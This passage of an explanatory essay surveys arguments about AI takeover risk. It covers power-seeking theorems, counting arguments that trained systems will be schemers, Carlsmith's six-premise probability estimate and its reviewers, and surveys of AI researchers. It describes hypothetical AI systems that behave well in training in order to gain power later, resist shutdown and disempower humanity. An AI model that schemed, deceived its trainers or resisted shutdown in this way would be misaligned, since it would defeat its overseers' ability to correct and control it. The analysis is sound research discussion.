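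In these theorems, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best an agent can expect to do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can be in. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Seeking power in this sense means keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but say that nobody yet understands formally when such agents would disempower anyone else.

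The theorem's "most" counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A company that trains a delivery robot rewards it for delivering parcels. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The three-quarters figure is therefore a share of the reward functions on a list, and it is a probability only if developers are equally likely to pick any of them.

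A trained system's goals may also differ from its reward function. Turner later came to think that he and many others had misunderstood this. He argued that in modern training, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the system, and nothing guarantees that the system will try to maximise it. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may come to like fetching sticks. Turner regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems and considered both of his papers to be among the irrelevant counting arguments. He still thought the papers might be informative about a system that plans around its own goals. He also remained worried about people who deliberately build AI agents for large projects, and about misuse by governments.

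Gallow avoids the question of training by asking what would follow if an agent's desires were random, and finds that rational agents would still lean towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the claim about preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without protecting its goals from change.

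Like Turner and colleagues, Gallow finds that agents have some tendency to keep their options open, but doubts that this leads to a takeover, because disempowering humanity would remove some options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow thinks nobody can show that AI agents will seek power in a dangerous sense without assuming more about what they want.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. Like Gallow, Tarsney uses randomly generated goals to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants. He concludes that power is useful for most goals under several definitions of power, but that this often predicts very little. Suppose an agent can take over either a shipping company or a research laboratory. Which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do, so knowing that it wants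 power doesn't tell us which it will choose.

Tarsney argues that the prediction works better for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve its goals, whatever they were. This makes the theory hard to check, because it is most informative about systems far more powerful than any researchers can safely test.

### The counting argument for scheming

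Another argument from numbers concerns scheming, the covert misalignment that Apollo Research's threat map takes as given. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument along these lines:

1. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training.
2. A schemer can score well with a wide range of long-term goals, because it behaves well now in order to gain power later.
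3. More of the possible high-scoring systems are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

A system that wants to prove theorems forever and one that wants to cover the Moon in solar panels could both decide to please their trainers until they were free to act. One can easily think of thousands more such goals, but few that would make a system value helpfulness for its own sake.

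Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A network has to learn something fairly specific to answer new questions correctly, whereas one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answer to new questions. Far more possible networks are therefore of the second kind, so the argument implies that training should almost always produce a network that only memorises.

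The test case is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A rule picked at random from all conceivable rules that get those 992 right would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. The share of these rules that get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. The network nevertheless learned to add numbers it had not seen.

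Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to a principle of indifference, the idea that we should give equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to prefer one. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For the same AI system, scheming gets 50% if an analyst lists "schemer" and "non-schemer", and 99.9% if the analyst lists 999 goals that would lead to scheming and one that wouldn't. Training also gives us reasons to prefer some possibilities, since it favours some solutions over others, as the addition network shows.

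Defenders of the argument have several replies. Evan Hubinger, who had made similar arguments, agreed that counting rules or functions is a mistake, but said his own arguments were about something else, such as the number of ways to set a network's parameters. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and many different settings can make a network behave identically. If most of the settings that score well produce schemers, that would be more relevant evidence than a count of rules or functions. But nobody knows how to count those settings for a large model, and Turner reports that Hubinger agrees.

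Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that work. Predicting memorisation before those methods existed might have been reasonable, and we may be in the same position with scheming today. This is a fair point about what to expect by default, before anyone has looked for a solution, but it supports a rather weak claim because it doesn't show how hard the solution will be to find.

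A looser version of the argument doesn't rely on an exact count. Training could produce a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why it won't. This avoids the false precision of assigning equal probabilities, but "seriously" could mean 2% or 60%. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming was about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system trained by standard methods. A strict count of goals would have put it close to 100%, so he must have given weight to much besides the count.

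Belrose and Pope's criticism succeeds against the strict version of the counting argument, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Someone who believed in scheming only because of that argument should lower their probability, perhaps by a lot, depending on what they would have believed without it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that even a sound argument for power-seeking would fall far short of establishing catastrophe. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents with many different goals will pursue it. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that they will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

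Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can want power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back for fear of retaliation. An AI system much stronger than everyone else would have less reason to fear retaliation, so much would depend on whether it cared about people at all.

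Thorstad also thinks that arguments from misalignment move too quickly from small errors to enormous ones. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this wouldn't cause anyone to lose control of it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad thinks the known examples of faulty training are far less severe than this, and he expects such errors to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

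To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand instructions less literally than older thought experiments supposed. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a scheming system would give the same answer. Thorstad notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it.

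He makes three objections to the power-seeking theorems. The simplest is that the theorems mostly support the wrong step in the argument. If optimal agents resist shutdown, a system that already aims to take over would be hard to stop, but this doesn't show that systems will have that aim.

Another objection is that the result is easy to change. Someone could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around doing pointless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By this reasoning, developers could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no better than being switched off, then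 the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

Finally, Thorstad objects to inferring how an agent is likely to behave from what most rearrangements of its values would favour. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks much the same would be true of an intelligent AI system with reasonably good training.

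That last step assumes that training is good enough to give the system decent values, which is the main point in dispute. Thorstad is right that we can infer little from the number of bad possibilities alone. But his confidence that a superintelligent system would prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity also needs evidence about how training shapes what systems care about. We know from long experience that human upbringing usually produces people who don't rob old ladies, but we have no comparable experience with superintelligent machines.

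Tarsney was responding to an earlier working paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which set out five challenges to the theorems. Tarsney grants that existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, and offers his own more general results as a partial repair. He says an argument for catastrophe would also need to show that it is hard to be confident, before deploying a system, that training has removed any tendency to seek power. It would then need to show that a superhuman system with that tendency would be dangerous, for example because it would probably succeed, or because eliminating people would be the best way to keep its power.

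Tarsney isn't sure that the first of these is true, and he doesn't defend the whole argument. He also observes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will seek power, and don't offer a comprehensive case against it. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't address Tarsney's results. A takeover by a power-seeking system remains plausible, but nobody has shown by argument alone that it is the default outcome.

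### What the arguments can justify

Pathway arguments are most useful for refuting claims that something can't happen. The agents in Turner and colleagues' model have no survival instinct, yet many of them do better by staying on. This refutes the claim that an AI system would never resist shutdown because it lacks one, however unusual such agents turn out to be in practice. Similarly, the agent with the bucket on its head refutes the idea that a system which scores well must be doing what its designers wanted.

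Pathway arguments can also show where safeguards would matter. Blocking a step that a pathway can't continue without stops that pathway, and a safeguard is especially useful when several pathways depend on the same step. For example, limiting an agent's access protects against both misalignment and malfunction, the triggers in Apollo Research's playbook. A company can see this without knowing how likely either problem is, but it would need to know that to work out whether the protection is worth the cost.

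Disputes over these arguments also suggest what researchers should measure. Thorstad predicts that training errors will become less likely as systems become more capable and learn from more varied situations. Researchers can test this by training systems of different sizes and checking how often each pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. Anyone who thinks most high-scoring systems are schemers could train the same model many times and see how much the resulting goals vary. Both experiments would be more informative than a longer list of imaginable goals, though neither would settle what a superintelligent system would do.

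A few comparisons of likelihood follow from logic alone. A takeover that requires an AI system to evade oversight can't be more likely than the evasion itself. In any pathway, an event can't be more likely than another event it requires.

Two people can agree about how control could fail and which safeguards might help, and still disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose both accept every step of the five-step takeover pathway as plausible, but one thinks each step is 90% likely once the previous steps have happened, and the other thinks each is 10% likely. The whole pathway is then about 59% likely on the first view and one in 100,000 on the second, so their estimates differ by a factor of almost 60,000.

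For the same reason, a pathway argument is not enough to rank loss of control against pandemics or nuclear war, which also have plausible pathways. Thorstad notes that many people who prioritise humanity's long-term future regard AI as the leading threat to human survival this century. He argues that doubts about the case for catastrophe make problems such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive to work on. This follows for anyone whose high estimate of the risk rested on the arguments he criticises. But rejecting those arguments doesn't justify a low estimate, and comparing the risks still requires judging how likely each step in a pathway is.

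## Giving each step of an argument a probability

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the takeover pathway into six premises. He estimated how likely each premise was if the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. The result was a probability of about 5% that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be, which includes permanent powerlessness as well as extinction.

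### Six premises and their product

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

| By 2070 | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Probability that this and all earlier premises are true |
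|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
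| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers interested only in whether control is lost can stop at the fifth row, because the sixth premise is about how bad that loss would be.

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He did not argue for it in the report, and he encouraged readers to substitute theirs. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but accepts his other five figures gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%.

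He had doubts about incentives mainly because companies might be able to do the same work with collections of specialised systems that don't plan or understand their situation. He found the third premise harder to judge. A system with imperfect aims can still be safe if those aims don't cause trouble in the situations it meets, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system was deceiving its developers.

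The fourth figure rises to 65% because the earlier premises already describe a dangerous situation, in which flawed systems are tempting to deploy and some companies are less careful than others. Carlsmith didn't go higher mainly because he hoped that smaller failures would come first and that people would respond to them. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage, equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas, was still far less than disempowering everyone.

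He did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that he had discussed it mostly with his friends and colleagues, who were unusually concerned about AI.

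In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. Several changes that would each look fairly small on their own would be enough to do this. For example, raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to read a draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the responses of 12 who agreed to make them public. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), a nearly four-million-fold difference among people responding to the same argument.

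| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% | Over 99% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% or less | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% |

The table omits Soares, who merged several premises, and one anonymous answer to the last premise, because the reviewer may have misread it.

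The reviewers' probabilities differed by the largest factors on whether safe systems would be much harder to build and whether failures would grow into permanent disempowerment. Thorstad gave these premises 0.1% and 0.5%. If he replaced those two figures with Carlsmith's and kept his other four, his estimate would rise about 32,000-fold, to 0.7%.

The pattern changes if we exclude Thorstad and an anonymous reviewer who also thought disempowerment extremely unlikely. The remaining estimates differ by a factor of about five on each of those two premises, and about nine on feasibility and on trillion-dollar failures. The reviewers therefore disagree about more than alignment. Some mainly expected advanced AI to arrive later, while others expected people to fix the problems before they became so expensive.

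Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel also reached similar totals, 0.5% and 0.4%, for different reasons. In his completed questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, helped by other AI systems and control over computing power. He also gave the last premise only 50%, because he thought the values of systems that did take over would probably be only subtly wrong. Garfinkel put more weight on the possibility that developers would find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Evidence that such selection works would change his estimate much more than Aschenbrenner's.

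In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put much the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower on the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They estimated the overall probability at 1%.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six median answers gives only 0.2%, but this doesn't mean they made a mistake. A group's median for the whole argument can be several times higher or lower than the product of its medians for the steps, because the person with the middle answer on one premise usually isn't the person with the middle answer on the next.

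### Why the probabilities must be conditional

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier steps as given. For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar failures is a conditional probability of this kind. The overall probability of reaching that point along his pathway is 13.5%. Multiplying the overall probabilities in the last column of his table would wrongly give about 0.003% instead of 5.1%, because it would count the same doubts again at every step.

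Mistakes like this are harder to notice when the steps have a common cause. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, each of which is 50% likely overall. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But suppose they all depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. In half of possible worlds it is hard to control and each step is 90% likely, and in the other half it is easy and each step is 10% likely. Each step is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of all five is now much higher:

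½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

Multiplication gives the same result if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The first step is 50% likely, but if it happens, we are probably in a world where AI is hard to control. That makes the second step 82% likely, the third 89%, and the last two about 90% each. The five figures multiply to 29.5%. If we knew only that each step was 50% likely overall, and not how the steps were connected, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 50%.

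*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay by a specialist in modelling complex inferences, proposes tracking such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each event from the events that influence it. Each event has a probability for every combination of those influences. For example, strong incentives might make people more likely both to build an advanced system and to deploy it. A network shows this connection explicitly, whereas in a simple chain the estimator has to remember it when judging how likely deployment is.

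The essay begins with an example in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most tasks) has a 30% chance of being feasible and, if it is, an 80% chance of being built. The overall probability that someone builds it is therefore 24%. The example then adds incentives to build AGI, which have a 60% chance of existing. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with incentives and 5% without them, which lowers the overall probability to about 17%.

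The author treats the difference as an error caused by leaving incentives out. But the new figures imply a 56% chance, rather than 80%, that someone builds AGI if it is feasible, so the estimate fell because that judgment changed. Adding detail may well improve people's judgments, but it doesn't lower a probability by itself. If the author had already allowed for the chance of weak incentives in the original 80%, the answer would have stayed at 24%.

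The essay uses a much larger network and estimates a 1.68% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070, or 5.32% if someone has built AGI by then. Most of the inputs come from other people's estimates, including those of Carlsmith and his reviewers, so the similarity to some of their results is not independent confirmation.

The essay also warns that people become overconfident when they overlook shared causes, just as someone might mistake one rumour heard from two people for two separate reports. This is a good warning about evidence, but when several steps must all happen, overlooking a cause that makes each one more likely leads people to underestimate their combined probability, as in the five-step example.

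In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a similar point about safeguards. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat humanity's protections against AI as a series of layers, each of which might fail. Grossi argues in response that, because the layers are related to one another, even someone with no idea how reliable they are should expect a higher risk than a first calculation might suggest.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

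Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to how people use this kind of calculation. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a very low overall probability for an event that may be quite likely.

Multiplying the probabilities of an event's stages could give too low a total for two reasons. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened and to revise their other beliefs accordingly, so they treat the stages as more independent than they are. People are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. If an event has ten stages that are each 99% likely given the previous ones, the whole event is about 90% likely, but someone who never goes above 90% for any stage would put it at about 35% at most.

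Carlsmith discusses both problems in his report. He replies that using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he wrote a shorter version of the argument with only three premises:

- APS systems become feasible by 2070 (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%).
- Deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%).

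These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original answer. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. Neither result is strong evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he deliberately tried to make the versions consistent and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Giving the long and short versions to different people and comparing their answers would be more informative.

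In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praises the report's reasoning and agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but considers that figure "much too low". His estimate has three stages similar to those in Carlsmith's shorter version, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. This is about 17 times Carlsmith's 4.6%. The number of stages can't explain the difference, because both estimates have three. Soares expects civilisation to respond incompetently even if alignment isn't especially difficult, and that belief explains much more of the disagreement than the format does.

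Soares also questions which outcome the stages should describe. If survival requires many things to go right, it may make more sense to multiply their probabilities instead. For example, suppose people survive only if they solve the technical problem, every leading company uses the solution, governments stop reckless competitors, and the arrangement lasts. If each is 70% likely given that the earlier ones happen, survival is 24% likely. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, similarly thought the focus on avoiding catastrophe drew attention away from what it would take to succeed.

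This way of dividing the problem has the same weakness in reverse. Someone who is reluctant to give high probabilities to the requirements for survival will overestimate the risk of catastrophe. Some of the requirements may also turn out to be unnecessary. For instance, governments may not need to stop anyone if systems are easy to align. Doing the calculation both ways is useful mainly because the two answers have to add up to 100%, so any other total means the estimates are inconsistent and need revising.

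A survey in Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* provides some evidence about the size of the effect. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities at six steps similar to Carlsmith's. He also asked them directly how likely an out-of-control AGI was to cause a catastrophe if someone built one. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gives 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

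The step-by-step figures were about a fifth to a quarter lower. This difference fits the fallacy but is far too small to explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, and it could have another cause. If people who gave high answers for one step tended to give high answers for the others, multiplying the group's averages would understate the average of their individual totals. The respondents also answered both kinds of question in one survey, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

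The charge is best understood as a warning about the numbers people choose, since the multiplication rule is correct. It applies to an estimate if its author estimated later steps without assuming the earlier ones were true, was unwilling to assign high probabilities where they were warranted, or treated an optional step as necessary. The fact that an argument has six steps doesn't show that its author made any of these mistakes.

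### Adding up several routes

Carlsmith acknowledges that his calculation gives a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because they could happen through pathways his argument doesn't cover. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that don't meet his definition might seek power. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

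Combining the probabilities of different routes to a loss of control requires knowing how much the routes overlap. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 2% probability. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If they overlap completely, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance is 2%.

Most real lists would fall between these extremes. A system might escape by stealing a password, persuading an employee or exploiting a software flaw, but all three routes require a system that is capable of escaping and willing to do so. It is clearest to estimate the probability of this shared requirement first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a system exists, and if it does, each of ten routes has an independent 10% chance of success. Each route is still 2% likely overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 20% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰),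 or about 13%.

This creates the opposite bias to the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst can always think of another route, and may give it 2% because a smaller number seems dismissive. If the ten routes are independent and each is actually 0.5% likely, the true total is 4.9%, but the analyst will report 18.3%. Splitting one route into several with different names can also inflate the total. Verbal arguments can have the same bias, since a writer who says there are many ways for things to go wrong can leave readers to imagine a large total without estimating the probability of any of them.

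### Uncertain probabilities and the choice of mean

So far each step has had a single probability, but people are often unsure what that probability should be. Bates argued that accounting for this uncertainty makes a low risk of AI catastrophe more likely than most people in the field believed. His headline figure was 1.6%, assuming someone builds AGI at some point, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

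Bates used his survey to describe the spread of opinion about each step, drew values at random from those spreads, and multiplied each set of draws to produce a "synthetic" forecast. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of possible risk levels, with about a third below 1% and 7.6% above 35%. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

A smaller example shows why so many of the results were low. Suppose there are three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. There are eight equally likely combinations:

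| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of combinations | Chance that all three steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

Four of the eight combinations give a risk below 1%, and seven give a risk below 10%. Bates is right that a single improbable step is enough to make the whole pathway unlikely, which is easy to miss when thinking only about averages.

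But the average risk across the eight combinations is 12.5%, the same result as giving each step its average probability of 50% and multiplying. Uncertainty about the steps changes the shape of the distribution but doesn't lower the overall probability of catastrophe. Bates got a much lower figure because he summarised his distribution with a geometric mean, which gives low values more influence than an arithmetic mean does.

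Critics of the essay objected that the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the possible risks. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 40% risk. The arithmetic mean is 20.5%, and the geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 0.40, is 6.3%. In 1,000 such situations, half of each kind, we would expect 5 catastrophes among the 500 with low risk and 200 among the 500 with high risk. That makes 205 in total, or 20.5%, whereas a 6.3% risk would imply only about 63.

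Bates used a slightly different version, which converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. In this example, it gives 7.6%. This version avoids a problem with the simpler geometric mean. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 99% towards heads or 99% towards tails. The geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, but the two should add up to 100%. Using odds gives 50% for each, which is correct because the coin's two possible biases are symmetrical, but that doesn't make 7.6% the right answer for the two worlds.

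The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's opinions. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 50%. The arithmetic mean is 5.1%, almost entirely because of the one high estimate, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.2%. Neither method is always best, because the lone forecaster may know something the others don't or may be wrong.

Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, so he has to treat his synthetic forecasts as possible worlds. The probability of catastrophe is then their arithmetic mean, about 9.7%, which is six times his headline figure. If the forecasts only represent differences of opinion, the geometric mean is easier to defend, but the share of forecasts below 3% is no longer the probability that our world has a risk below 3%. Bates replied to critics that he preferred the geometric mean for this kind of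 data but considered the distribution more important than any single summary of it.

The result also depends on drawing each step's probability separately. In the three-step example, if all the steps have the same true probability, either 10% or 90%, the average risk is 36.5% instead of 12.5%. People who think AI will be hard to align often think it will be hard to stop as well, and they could be right about both for the same reason. Bates acknowledged that his conclusions hold only under fairly specific assumptions about how the steps fit together.

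His practical advice is more persuasive than his headline figure. If the risk might be either 1% or 40%, learning which is correct could be very valuable, and reporting only the average, 20.5%, would hide this. He recommended more research into questions that would distinguish the two cases, such as whether people could stop a misaligned system that had already acquired substantial resources. He added that even 1.6% is not negligible, and that he would have to think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor told him it carried that chance of death.

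### A model readers can change

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built as part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. Users choose a time frame and set six sliders, and the software calculates the chance of reaching each stage. They can also switch to a reviewer's answers, or change a single answer to see how it affects the result. This makes it easy to find which premise causes a disagreement.

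Its developers hope that models can make arguments about AI less polarised. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. The example is encouraging, but those organisations could inspect the platforms, whereas two people using the AI model may discover that they disagree about whether failures would grow into permanent disempowerment and still have no way to settle the question.

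The result also depends heavily on how opinions are summarised. The software gives a median of 9.15% among Carlsmith's reviewers, whereas the median of the overall estimates that the 12 reviewers published is about 2.75%. The software probably takes the median for each premise and then multiplies these medians, which gives roughly 8% to 10%, depending on how one handles the incomplete answers. Either figure could accurately be described as the "median" view of nearly the same group.

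Because specialists disagreed so widely, the developers fitted a probability distribution to the answers for each question instead of relying on one average. From these distributions, they estimated that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% would put it above 27%. Yet three of the 12 reviewers gave overall estimates of 30% or more. The fitted distributions may have missed these high estimates because they combined one person's high answer on one premise with another person's low answer on the next. Soares, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo were pessimistic about nearly every premise, and their answers on different premises probably weren't independent.

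Users can also include arguments from outside the six premises, such as the argument that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, so creating something more intelligent may be dangerous. Users say how strongly these arguments support the conclusion that a catastrophe will happen, and how much weight they deserve compared with Carlsmith's premises. On a simple weighted average, someone who gets 5% from the premises and 20% from the outside arguments, and gives the premises three times as much weight, would end up at 8.75%. The weights are also matters of judgment, and making them equal would raise the answer to 12.5% without any new evidence about AI.

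## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

Carlsmith and his reviewers worked through an argument before giving a probability. Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from a simpler procedure, in which researchers ask a group of people a question and summarise the answers. The summaries range from about 0.1% for one group to about 50% for another. Researchers have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether to show participants one another's reasons, and how to combine the answers.

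### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figures come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed nearly everyone who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before and offered $50 for a response (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They heard back from 2,778 people, about 15% of those they reached.

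Each person saw only some of the questions. 1,321 people answered one that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

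The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave high answers. If ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, their median is 5% and their mean is 15.8%. The median describes a typical respondent, and it would stay at 5% if the most worried person switched from 70% to 100%. The mean suits a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that it suited the possible worlds in Bates's calculation. Campaigners can truthfully quote whichever figure helps them, but neither figure shows how widely the respondents disagreed.

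People who repeat these figures also tend to change the event they refer to. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey asked about extinction as well as permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

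Catastrophes from "future AI advances" include some that don't involve losing control of AI, such as a war in which one side deliberately uses AI to exterminate the other. Grace and colleagues therefore asked some respondents about human inability to control advanced AI, and asked others the original question with a time limit.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
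|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first and last rows would be incoherent as one group's beliefs. Every catastrophe that results from people's inability to control advanced AI also results from AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should have held similar views. A difference in means this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The medians were also 5% and 10% when they asked the same two questions in 2022.

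The most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. People who read about "future AI advances" may think of medical research and better software, while "inability to control" brings a particular disaster to mind. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and given the probability of catastrophe in that case, which is higher than the overall probability.

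It would be a mistake to quote the 10% as the risk from loss of control and the 5% as the risk from AI in general. The medians also exaggerate the difference, because respondents tend to give round numbers. If many of them are deciding between 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion can double the median.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, giving a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. That median is double the 5% for the 2023 question about "future AI advances", but it equals the median for the question about control, which had a slightly higher mean. Only a comparison of identically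 worded questions can show whether researchers became more worried.

### How far wording can move an answer

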